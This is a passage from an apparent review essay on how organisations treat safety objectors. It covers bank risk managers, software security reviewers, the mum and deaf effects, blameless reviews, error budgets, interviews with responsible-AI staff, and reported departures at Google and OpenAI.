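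Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied subprime mortgages that lenders made to sell to investors. A lender who sells a loan has less reason to care whether the borrower can repay it. Lenders whose risk managers were paid more relative to other top executives made loans that defaulted less often. High pay may give risk managers the standing to refuse loans, but it may also attract better risk managers, who would spot more bad loans at any rank. More heavily regulated lenders made worse loans, which suggests that outside rules were a poor substitute for someone with influence inside the firm.

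All these researchers treated the risk manager's pay as a possible cause of good decisions, and none followed what happened to risk managers who objected. Rank did not always protect them. Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, lost his job in 2004 and later told Parliament that he had warned the bank it was growing too fast. HBOS denied that he lost his job because of the warnings. The bank needed a government-backed rescue in 2008.

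### What independent staff don't hear

Safety staff who work alongside a team often hear about problems in conversation before anyone has written them down. They may also come to share the team's hopes for the release date. If a company moves them to a separate department to protect them from the team's managers, they may be freer to object but hear about fewer problems.

Safety reviewers in a separate department may press for delays more often but hear about fewer faults, and these effects could cancel out. Suppose a pump company has 100 serious faults over several years. A reviewer who sits with the developers learns of 80 and presses for a delay in half of those cases, or 40. A reviewer in a separate department learns of only 45 but presses for a delay in 90% of those cases, which is also about 40. Nobody seems to have measured these two rates in a real company, so we can only guess whether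 moving the safety staff would help.

Boeing separated employees from the design engineers, but some went on reporting to their old supervisors. This defeated the purpose of the move, though the old supervisors may also have been the people who knew the work. NASA's arrangement is a compromise in which technical authorities take part in the programme's meetings and see its data, but someone outside the programme pays them and hears their appeals.

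A committee at the top of a company is even further from the work. At banks covered by the Dodd-Frank Act, the board's risk committee relies on reports from the chief risk officer, who relies on what traders and lenders disclose. The committee and the officer can both be fully independent and still learn about a bad loan too late.

The NRC keeps people who helped form the disputed position off its review panels where possible, so panel members may start out knowing less about the case than anyone else involved. They can catch up if they have time. The 2023 rules gave them 75 business days to read the records and interview people, but under the new targets the whole process should take no more than 21.

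## Field studies of testers, security staff and bad news in software teams

Software companies release products far more often than NASA launches spacecraft, so their testers and security reviewers may have to object every week, often to the same people. Researchers have interviewed these staff and sometimes worked alongside them, so they can describe working relationships that last for years, which cannot be studied in experiments with strangers.

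### How people came to be blockers

In software, "blocker" originally meant a kind of fault. Bugzilla, a fault-tracking program that Mozilla released in 1998, used the word for the most serious faults, those that stop developers or testers from working. The word also suits Scrum, a popular method in which teams work in short cycles and meet briefly every day to say what is holding them up. If a developer says every morning that she is waiting for the security review, her colleagues may soon call the reviewer a blocker as well as the review.

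Arora, Larios Vargas and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services*, interviewed 16 people at 11 financial companies in Europe, North America and South America. Six mentioned the "blocker CVE" as a problem. A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of known security flaws, and it becomes a blocker when it stops development work. One security analyst said developers then cannot continue until they have fixed the flaw completely, which hurts productivity a little but is "a necessary evil". Used this way, "blocker" is a useful instruction about what to fix first.

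Interviewees also described how developers see the people who find flaws. A cyber-security manager said that if his team abused its power and uploaded thousands of requirements, developers would see the team as "the police". Another interviewee, who trains programmers, has them hack a casino for points because otherwise they would treat him as "another compliance nuisance". Vachon, who leads an information security programme at Bloomberg, writes in *Security Mismatch* (2023) that the security team that says no to everything is a common trope in companies.

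According to Help Net Security's *Development vs. security*, 61% of developers said it was critical that security did not block or slow down development. Developers could hold that view and still respect the people who cause delays. Nobody seems to have counted how often colleagues call a reviewer a blocker, or checked whether those reviewers get worse ratings. There is good evidence of friction between developers and security staff, but very little on how it affects careers.

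### Developers and testers

Some of the friction between developers and security testers would exist whoever held the jobs. Assal, Morkonda and colleagues (2025), in *Software security in practice*, interviewed 13 developers about 15 North American companies. They interpreted the answers with activity theory, which looks at who does a piece of work, what they want to achieve and which community they belong to. In this analysis, developing a product and testing its security are separate activities, in which developers mainly want the product to work and security testers mainly want it to be secure.

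Developers also often have incentives to give security a low priority. One told Assal and colleagues that people would blame him less for a bad security decision than for one that caused an ordinary bug, so he gave security a lower priority. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22 of 26 practitioners considered security features important but less important than what the product does. A developer of real-estate software gave the order as "functionality, performance, security". Seven participants said that customers did not see security as adding business value.

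Managers cannot count the attacks that security staff prevent. Companies in the financial study instead tracked measures such as the number of open flaws, incident response times and the "top security defaulters". Developers on a team named as a defaulter are unlikely to welcome the next review.

The cyber-security manager also described a dilemma for reviewers. A product owner, who decides what a team builds next, asks the security team to exempt a flaw so that the release can go ahead, and promises to fix it straight afterwards. If an attacker uses the flaw, the business asks the security team why it wasn't fixed. Reviewers must therefore either delay the release or risk blame for a decision that mainly helped someone else.

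Relations between developers and testers varied a great deal in the interviews by Assal and colleagues. One developer called them "bad" and said that testers ran through their test cases and reported "fail" with "zero knowledge" of the code. At another company, testers asked the developers whether they had understood the program correctly before they filed a bug. A tester there tested whether an ordinary program could reach an operating system's protected memory. It could, and he thought this meant that everything was fine. A developer who looked at the test had to tell him that he had found a serious flaw.

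Testers who talk to developers may get on better with them and catch more faults. But Assal and colleagues heard only the developers' side, and testers might have had their own complaints about developers who hand over code without trying it first. Some of the interviews are also old, since the researchers presented early results in 2018.

### Late reviews and long queues

For *Relationship Status* (2025), Naji, Gutfleisch and Naiakshina interviewed 14 developers and 13 security experts about working together in Scrum. They concluded that three of Scrum's core values, openness, respect and courage, were missing from the relationship. According to Chuniversiteit's summary of the study, *The complicated relationship between developers and security experts in Scrum*, the two groups mostly communicated through written guidelines, automatic alerts and third parties such as managers. They rarely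 spoke directly, and did so mainly when one side could not solve a problem without the other.

Developers described security experts as distant and unwilling to compromise. The experts found developers hard to reach and thought they undervalued security work. Both groups may have been describing the same few encounters. If they talk only when something has gone wrong, each group will mostly see the other under pressure and see little of its ordinary good work.

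There are also too few experts for the number of development teams, so developers wait a long time for answers and some experts burn out. An information security architect in the financial study was on a team that supported more than 3,000 applications. Three interviewees in that study said security work piled up when several teams were about to release. One added that the delays could damage trust, because security staff then had no time for developers' other requests.

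Security reviews can pile up even when a company has enough reviewers on average. Suppose two reviewers each complete one review a day, and 40 teams each need one review every four weeks, which is exactly as many as the reviewers can complete. If 20 teams ask at various times during the first three weeks and the other 20 all ask on the last Monday, the reviewers will be idle for a third of the first three weeks and then need two weeks to clear the queue. The last team will conclude that security is slow, although the reviewers had spare time earlier in the month.

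Many companies also schedule testing for the end of a development cycle. Lopez, Sharp and colleagues (*Security Responses in Software Development*, 2023) observed a British maker of workforce software whose teams spent six weeks developing features, then two weeks making fixes and checking that old features still worked. If a tester finds a design flaw in week seven, developers may have to redo work from week one. Reimann, a security consultant, links such late findings to defensive reactions from developers under pressure to deliver. The pump engineer has the same problem, because she found the alarm failures by testing a finished update.

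### Bad news that nobody reports

Reviewers can object only to faults they find or are told about. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser coined the term "mum effect" for people's reluctance to pass on bad news. The information systems researcher Mark Keil and his colleagues have tested it in software projects, often with role-playing experiments in which participants read about a troubled project and say how willing they would be to report its problems.

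In *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, Park, Im and Keil (2008) looked at who was at fault and how urgent the problem was. Their results suggest that managers can make people more willing to report by stressing how little time is left to correct defects before delivery. In other experiments, Keil and colleagues examined organisational climate, whether managers had the same information as the employee, and whether people could shift the blame to someone else. They ran the blame-shifting experiment in the United States and South Korea because ideas about losing face may differ between cultures.

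Many of these experiments are based on the assumption that an employee first judges whether the state of a project ought to be reported, then whether reporting it is her responsibility, and finally whether she is willing to do it. Petter, Randolph and colleagues repeated earlier research in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (2016) and did not find some of the expected links. People who saw a project as riskier were not necessarily more likely to say that its status ought to be reported, and seeing wrongdoing did not significantly affect how responsible they felt for reporting it. Petter and colleagues suggest that well-known company scandals, and the laws that followed, may have changed how people respond.

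If the replication is right, teaching engineers about danger may not be enough to make them report it. A junior developer at the pump company might know that a failed alarm can kill a patient and still assume that telling the manager is the test department's job. The company could avoid some of this by naming the person who must report an unexplained alarm failure.

### Bad news that nobody acts on

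Managers do not always act on bad news. Keil and Robey called this the "deaf effect" in a 2001 study of information systems auditors. Some of the auditors had reported major problems, but the organisation carried on regardless. The deaf effect is one reason companies keep spending money on failing projects.

*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes an experiment that closely resembles the pump engineer's case. In it, 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems, while management wanted the system in use. They could go ahead or hold the system for further testing. Cuellar varied the credibility of the person reporting the problems and whether reporting them was part of that person's job. Both affected how relevant participants found the report, and those who found it relevant were more willing to hold the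 system.

*The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014) likewise concludes from a laboratory experiment that people ignore bad news from someone who is not credible or whose job does not include reporting it. This is encouraging for testers and security reviewers because it suggests that managers will take their warnings more seriously than the same warnings from a developer without that role, even though colleagues may call them blockers. It fits the earlier finding that observers judge objectors less harshly when they expect the objection.

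*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006) described an earlier experiment in which the reporter's gender also affected how relevant the report seemed. So a job title may not protect every reviewer equally. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) found that decision makers were also more likely to ignore bad news if they had an illusion of control or saw their surroundings as highly political.

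Credibility in a company also depends on whether earlier warnings were right, and many of the alarms that security staff pass on from automatic tools are false. The cyber-security manager in the financial study said that 40 of the first 200 alarms from a new tool might be real. Another interviewee put the share of false alarms at 96.6%. At that rate, a developer who dismissed 200 alarms would be right about 193 times but would leave about seven real flaws in the product. If security staff forward every alarm unchecked, developers learn to ignore them, including the real ones.

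Both effects may have contributed to the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes news reports that a consulting firm gave a clear warning in March 2013 and that some senior White House officials heard about it in April. Yet some members of Congress said they were still being told in September that the project was on track. The site opened on 1 October and worked very badly. The warning had apparently reached officials who could act on it, but not the members of Congress who were supposed to oversee them.

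### Demands that earn hostility

Developers have some good reasons for disliking security reviews. Vachon describes reviewers who arrive late, list problems without saying which are serious, and seem to change their requests with every review. In his invented but familiar example, a product manager listens to such a list, asks only whether the security team is stopping the release, and then ships the product. When people ignore them, some reviewers resort to scare tactics, which makes relations worse.

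Six of the 16 interviewees in the financial study had problems with security guidelines, which people did not follow or could not interpret. The cyber-security manager said his company's guidelines were so vague about the order of tests that they practically did not exist. *I’d Like to Have an Argument, Please* (2018), based on interviews with app security experts, concludes that management checklists offer developers little help. According to Chuniversiteit, security experts also sometimes ask for a change that they think is simple but that takes developers weeks.

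Debi Ashenden and Angela Sasse put some of the responsibility on security leaders in a 2013 paper whose title includes the question "Their own worst enemy?" They interviewed five chief information security officers in depth. The officers struggled to gain credibility because they felt they lacked power, were unsure of their role and did not engage well with other employees. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the officers were describing their own failings and had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

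Developers are easily blamed for carelessness when nobody has told them what to do. Lopez and colleagues cite experiments in which students, freelancers and professionals did not write code to store passwords securely unless explicitly asked. A reviewer who takes ten seconds to write "improve security" in a ticket may leave a developer guessing for two days. Similarly, "I'm not comfortable with this release" is too vague an objection to the pump update. The engineer should name the two test runs and ask someone to find out why the pump kept going.

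A reviewer cannot always say how likely an accident is. Boisjoly could not put numbers on his worry about cold O-rings, and a rule that reviewers must quantify every danger would have silenced him sooner. But a reviewer can usually say what evidence would settle the question. That gives developers a definite task, and a manager can estimate how long it will take.

### Security champions and earlier reviews

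Some companies train a developer on each team as a "security champion", who answers colleagues' questions, reviews code and keeps in touch with the security department. Three interviewees in the financial study described such a role. One said the basic training takes only a few days, but champions have to keep learning afterwards. If 40 teams share two security reviewers, the champions can answer many of the simpler questions, leaving the reviewers more time for difficult ones.

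*An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021) draws on eight months in which one of the researchers worked three days a week as a software engineer at an American company. The team had five software engineers, including one with a strong background in security whom the company had empowered to promote safer methods. The team's security practices improved, which Tuladhar and colleagues attribute to engineers seeing how security applied to the code they were working on, instead of hearing about it in general terms.

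The specialist's help was also sometimes obvious to everyone. While reviewing code, he found that a colleague had misused an encryption library. The team investigated and found that the mistake could have made the program run out of memory. Yet after more than 18 months on the team, he did not know every detail of the product, and some of his proposals did not fit it. An outside reviewer with half a day for each product would presumably do worse.

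Tuladhar and colleagues studied only one team, and managers had told it to take security more seriously two months before the researcher arrived, so it is hard to say how much the specialist would have achieved without that support. The team's practices improved, but nobody could have measured whether fewer attacks succeeded in eight months on a team that small.

Like other reviewers who sit with the developers, security champions may hear about a flaw early but find it hard to stop a release over it. A company could use them to find problems and leave the final decision on serious flaws to someone outside the team, much as NASA does.

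Earlier reviews would prevent some of the late conflicts. Eleven of the 16 people in the financial study said their companies tried to build security in from the beginning. One architect compared leaving it until the end to having ten holes to cover and only two hands. In ITPro's *Agile development has a security problem*, an expert says that security treated as a feature competes with all the other features waiting to be built and will probably lose. The alternative is to require security of every feature. A developer then cannot call a login page finished until it stores passwords safely, and nobody has to argue for security as a separate job.

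An early review helps only with problems that somebody can foresee. The pump company would have been wise to discuss in the first week what should happen when an alarm sounds, but it might still have found the two failures only after 400 test runs.

### Incident reviews without blame

Many software companies hold a "blameless" review after a failure. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, explained the idea in a 2012 essay. Engineers describe in detail what they did, saw and expected to happen, without fear of punishment. The reviewers assume that each decision made sense to the person at the time and try to find out why. If a developer at the pump company had switched off an alarm check, the reviewers would ask what he had read in the test report and whether the program should have let him do it alone.

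Blameless reviews are meant to help organisations learn about errors that people would otherwise hide, as staff seem to have done in some of Edmondson's hospital units. Support for these reviews comes mainly from this kind of research and from practitioners' experience, because few researchers have compared similar companies with and without them.

A review can avoid blaming people and still hold them responsible. One developer in the study by Assal and colleagues paid less attention to security because nobody would hold him accountable for it. A company can choose not to punish the developer who wrote a faulty alarm check and still expect him to fix it by a set date.

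These reviews usually start with an incident, so they tend to overlook objections that prevented one. The pump company could review the two failed runs in the same way, even if no patient was at risk. It could also review a delay that turned out to be unnecessary and judge the engineer's request by what she knew at the time. But the review will help her little if her manager listens politely and then gives her a lower rating at the annual appraisal.

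### Error budgets

Engineers at Google popularised another way to reduce arguments over releases. Before anyone knows which release will cause trouble, developers and the people who keep the service running agree on an error budget, which is the amount of failure they will accept. If a service must be available 99.9% of the time over 30 days, it may fail for 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or 43.2 minutes.

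| Day | Length of outage | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 minutes | 31.2 minutes |
| 11 | 20 minutes | 11.2 minutes |
| 19 | 15 minutes | Overspent by 3.8 minutes |

On day 19 the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability, though it may still release urgent fixes. If the budget always covers the previous 30 days, the first outage drops out of the count at the end of day 34. The team then has 8.2 minutes left and can release new features again. No individual has to refuse a release, so there is nobody to resent for blocking it. The agreement also stops cautious staff from refusing a release on reliability grounds while budget remains.

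A rule like this works only if managers keep to it when it becomes inconvenient. The team that Tuladhar and colleagues studied installed a scanner to check the outside code it used for known flaws. The scanner was on by default and stopped engineers from adding their work to the product when it found problems. The team later switched it off by default and opened a ticket to deal with the flaws separately. This may have been sensible, since old flaws were holding up new work. Unlike a scanner, though, a reviewer who is bypassed can complain to a director.

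Error budgets suit failures that are frequent, small and easy to measure. Customers can put up with 43 minutes without a website, and the company can make up for a bad month with a better one. A pump company cannot make up for a patient's death by having no deaths the following month, and no hospital would agree to a monthly allowance of deaths.

The budget also gives almost no warning of a rare disaster. If each release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one, the company has about a 90% chance of making 100 releases without a disaster, and its budget would look untouched throughout. It would need about 3,000 releases without a disaster to be 95% confident that the risk was no higher than one in 1,000. Most companies will replace the product long before then, and each new version may carry a different risk.

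The pump company could still agree in advance on a limit for test results. For example, if alarms stopped the pump in fewer than 99.9% of test runs, it could hold the update until someone had explained the failures. Two failures in 400 runs is a success rate of 99.5%, so the company would hold the update without the engineer having to ask. The rule would sometimes cause an unnecessary delay. A pump that met the standard exactly would still fail two or more times in 400 runs about 6% of the time.

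Such limits cover only the dangers that someone has thought to test for. An engineer who notices a new kind of failure has no agreed number to cite, so she has to persuade her manager herself.

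## Interview studies of AI ethics and responsible-AI staff

AI ethics staff at technology companies, whose work is often called "responsible AI", check whether products such as recommendation systems or facial recognition programs treat some groups unfairly, invade people's privacy or do other harm. They are a safety function, but they seldom have an agreed numerical threshold for deciding whether a product can be released, and most of the time they have to persuade managers. The best-known interviews with them date from about 2019 to 2022, largely before chatbots became a mass product.

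### Three early studies

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Most said their companies acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. In several cases, a company had set up a full-time team only after volunteers found possible bias in a model that was about to go into use. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, though the researchers did not say why.

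For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff at large companies. They also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars. Co-workers were generally friendly to the ethics staff and said they were happy to help, but often did not carry out the staff's recommendations. Ali and colleagues call the ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because the companies gave them a task but little authority, and left them to win support for it themselves.

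The third study, *It's about power*, covered software engineers in general. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 engineers who had had ethical concerns about their work and interviewed 21 of them. Only one interviewee worked for one of the largest technology companies at the time. The researchers sorted the concerns by how much of the employer's business they called into question.

| What the engineer objected to | Example | What happened |
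|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in a simulation of construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry mistake. |
| A feature | Rounding off map coordinates, which could wrongly deny people flood insurance | The client said she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. |
| A whole product | Telecoms software that he suspected a spy agency was using | He thought he had no power because the product was already in use, and worked less hard on it. |
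| The company's business | Payday lending | He saw no point in objecting, since he would be asking the founders to shut the company. |

These cases come from only three people describing their own experiences, with one engineer describing the first two, but companies would plausibly rather fix a bug than give up a product. The pump engineer's objection belongs near the top of the table because her company also wants alarms that work. In a similar case, an engineer thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not do it, and managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update.

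### No say over the launch

At the companies Ali and colleagues studied, product managers usually controlled the money and time for a product, and ethics staff could only advise them. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president was willing to let the team get in the way of a launch. One interviewee said product teams simply felt pressure "to get this thing out", and they were not necessarily hostile. They also tended to ask for advice after a model was trained, when even a modest suggestion could delay the launch. Late security reviews cause the same problem for software teams, and the reviewers get called blockers.

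Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director who did not work on ethics. He had never consulted his company's fairness team, and said that small teams could not audit every product. He also said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, but academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at which 13 groups discussed how companies could do better. Several groups wanted many people, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. This very strong form of stop authority could easily stop too much. If ten people could each veto a harmless product, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so by mistake, at least one would veto it about 40% of the time.

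If a safety team lacks such authority, managers can limit what it is allowed to find. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work. Red teamers attack an AI system on purpose to find out what harm it can do. Most said companies brought them in after building the software. One tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day that they should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. Another described attacks on an AI weather system. Managers at first thought the fake disaster reports it produced would make good publicity, but they became furious when the attacks exposed a flaw the defenders could not repair, and ordered the testers to stop. In a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Five of the 17 interviewees were university researchers, so the study is weaker evidence about companies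 than its size suggests, but these stories are hard to explain as misunderstandings.

### Other people's numbers

Companies often judge product teams by a few main metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams feared a fairer model would be less accurate or bring in less money. One said he had not found this to be true in practice, but he still had to spend time reassuring people. He thought that making ethics one of the company's main metrics "would have just changed everything".

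Many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had to report their work in terms of clicks, new users or customers lost. Volunteers also had trouble explaining this work in their performance reviews. Repenning and Sterman found the same problem in factories, where nobody gets credit for preventing a crisis. Ethics specialists face a further difficulty because even when harm happens, it may affect people who are not customers and be missing from the company's figures.

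Incentives seem to matter most for work that needs a team and a budget. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, found that resource-intensive group activities such as audits had the strongest link with company incentives. Some of the less demanding things that individuals can do alone had no such link. A company may therefore get a good deal of responsible work from individuals without rewarding it, but it probably won't get many audits that way.

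### Managers who help, and then move

Ethics staff have little formal authority, so they depend on people who happen to like them or their work. One told Ali and colleagues that he tried to identify the most influential person on each team and made sure that person was present when he presented results. Another said that she needed engineers' help but could not message them too often. Several people in the study by Rakova and colleagues thought that managers listened to their concerns because of their own seniority. If so, a junior colleague with the same concern might not be heard.

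Some engineers told Widder and colleagues that they found it hard to raise concerns because their boss was friendly. One said working remotely had helped, because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

Reorganisations can undo months of relationship building. An intern interviewed by Ali and colleagues had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects earlier staff had tried. Software companies reorganise often for reasons unrelated to ethics, so this disruption need not be deliberate. Engineers can still write code after their allies move, but ethics workers may have to build new relationships from scratch.

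A reorganisation can also remove the ethics team itself. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) reports that Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying it had moved individual staff into product teams. Staff who sit with developers may well hear about more problems, as embedded security specialists do, but they may also report to the person whose launch they want to delay.

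### Who can afford to object

One ethics worker in the study by Ali and colleagues had started his company's AI ethics work and later resigned. He expected to discover a serious problem one day around the time of a launch and have to become a whistleblower, and he realised that nothing would protect him. Another said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it".

The risk is greater for people who depend most on their jobs. An engineer told Widder and colleagues that Indians in the United States on H-1B visas must find new work quickly if they lose a job or else leave the country. Others mentioned children, prices or "Money". One felt free to act partly because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. Fear of dismissal can deter employees without any threat from a manager, but some managers did make threats. One told a contractor who had raised an ethical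 concern that the aid sector was small and his career in it was pretty much over.

A woman of colour working in AI ethics told Ali and colleagues that people who had experienced discrimination were often the most committed to the work, and so felt they had to speak up more. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black researcher whose departure from Google had made headlines, as evidence of what could happen to them.

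None of the three studies compared how often employers punished people from different groups. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret. If visa holders mostly keep quiet, a company may see in its records that it almost never punishes them for objecting, and could wrongly conclude that they feel as free to object as everyone else.

### Tactics and what they cost

Many ethics workers avoid talking about ethics. One told Ali and colleagues that she hardly ever used the word "fairness" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This approach works well when the harm is also a defect, as it would be if a face-recognition program often failed on dark skin. She can't use it to object to a product that does what its makers want, such as a model that finds people likely to take on too much debt.

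An engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues was worried that a program that picked people out of a crowd could be used for surveillance. He persuaded his managers to build a less worrying one, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, by telling them that the team was too small for the original project. That argument would no longer apply if the managers hired enough engineers.

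Staff can also warn of scandals and fines. Some interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a product. But an ethics worker who argues on financial grounds can lose if preventing the harm would cost the company more than the scandal would on average. Suppose that slowing down a sharing feature would cost a company $2 million in advertising revenue, while doing nothing carries a 1% chance of a scandal that would cost it $100 million, or $1 million on average. The company makes more money by doing nothing, even if the same scandal would do $500 million of damage to the public.

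A law that makes the company pay for the damage would change its financial calculation, which helps explain why the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted regulation. But legal arguments work only where the law applies and someone enforces it. An engineer at a Chinese online retailer told Ren and colleagues that her company aimed to be the second-least compliant on AI safety, because regulators would target the worst offender.

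Ethics staff in the study by Ali and colleagues worked closely with teams that cared about ethics and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. Building allies this way takes time, and it can draw attention away from the riskiest products, since the teams that care least may well be the ones building them.

Measuring harm makes it harder to dismiss and gives engineers a target. They may then ask for a pass mark. When an ethics worker showed engineers a tool for testing fairness, some asked whether they needed 80% or 85%. He had no good answer, because how much inequality to allow in a product is not a technical question. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) argues that numbers make ethics work look legitimate at the expense of people's own experience of harm. A company can also demand numbers that nobody can supply. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had to prove the company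 would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong.

Some engineers refused the work or quit. Resigning sometimes stopped a project, because the client lost confidence or nobody else could do the job. In another case the company hired a replacement, and the engineer thought he might have done more good by taking the contract and doing the work badly.

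### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More companies now have people whose official job is responsible AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, responsible-AI work often depended on individual advocates. Since 2023, more studies have described dedicated roles and routine tests for bias, and in some companies good documentation counts towards employees' performance targets. This is progress on the earlier problem that volunteers got no credit for this work in their performance reviews.

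More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give AI ethics work lower priority than other AI development. Teams are short of staff and time, and many studies link this to burnout. The count of papers may overstate how common these problems are, since researchers who ask people about obstacles will hear about them. Most comparisons over time are between different groups of people, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They thought that AI ethics had come to be seen as more important, though this does not mean that it had gained more power.

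For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. A governance team there had prepared responsible-AI templates, training and step-by-step instructions, but in the project meetings it attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. One project team filled in the templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. The data scientists did not think the governance team's concerns applied to their work, though they do not seem to have resented the team.

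Nahar and colleagues then used a language model to write specific and surprising stories about harm that a participant's own kind of product might cause. In one, a maintenance system neglects a lift because only one disabled employee uses it. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary ones. The researchers did not check whether this extra attention changed a product. Vivid stories may also lead people to worry about the harms that make the best stories instead of the most likely harms.

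*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports that practitioners from a range of industries said speed and measurable performance still came before ethical reflection. In a 2024 survey of 421 developers, cited in IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

### The people who did not talk

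Most of these findings come from people who agreed to talk about a sensitive subject. Many of those who declined to be interviewed by Ali and colleagues cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of the 25 who accepted would not let the researchers record them. People who did not take part may include some with worse experiences and some who were content and saw no reason to spend an hour discussing obstacles.

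The interviews also leave out managers, who may remember events differently. A manager accused of ignoring an ethics worker because of a deadline may remember a vague warning about a small risk. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. This suggests that some managers who seem to ignore ethics staff have never met them.

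Hardly any of the interviewees worked on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to safety teams at frontier AI developers. A bias specialist can often show that a product fails for some users today, while someone who worries that a future model could help make a biological weapon may have much less evidence and will probably find it harder to persuade a manager who wants numbers. But a company that publicly warns of such dangers may find it awkward to ignore staff who raise them.

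In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) examined OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that competition can weaken ethical oversight even where the formal structures remain. The study relied on company documents, public statements and published reports rather than interviews, so it could not establish how managers at those companies treat the people who object.

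## Reported cases inside frontier AI developers

Most of what outsiders know about safety objections at frontier AI developers comes from news stories, open letters and the companies' replies. The company and the person who objected often agree on much of what happened but disagree about why that person left.

### Google, 2020 and 2021

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. She and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied that she would remove her own name if Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had criticised the paper. Otherwise, she said, she would agree a date to leave. In early December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, partly because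 of a critical email she had sent to a group of colleagues.

Gebru says that Google fired her and that she did not resign. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research and that she submitted it for review too late. The difference between resigning and being fired also matters to researchers, because a study of Google's personnel records would presumably count her as having left by choice.

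Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, then searched her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and said she had moved confidential documents out of the company. The pump engineer would risk the same accusation if she sent the test log to an outsider.

### OpenAI, 2024

Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (April 2024) that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety, and Izmailov had spent time on the safety team. It was not clear what they were supposed to have leaked.

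Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* describes Aschenbrenner's later account of his dismissal. He said that he had warned the board about weak security, and that the "leak" was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. OpenAI objected to a planning timeline in it, but he noted that the company had already published a similar one. Before he was fired, a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company. He was also one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Sam Altman's return as chief executive after the board fired Altman in November 2023. OpenAI has said that his security concerns were not the reason he left. Managers could have held the warning, the unsigned letter or the shared document against him, and outsiders cannot tell which influenced the decision.

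Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team studied how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. Nobody seems to have punished him, but by his own account he had been losing the argument over resources for some time. His departure is a good example of what Albert Hirschman called exit, which means leaving an organisation because one is dissatisfied with it.

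That same month, reporters found that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused anyway. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, puts his shares at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI dropped the terms and later published a Raising Concerns Policy.

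The terms also barred anyone who had signed from saying publicly that they had left over safety, so outsiders who counted complaints before May 2024 would have found too few. Someone who left another company quietly may likewise have been content, or may have signed a contract that prevented them from speaking.

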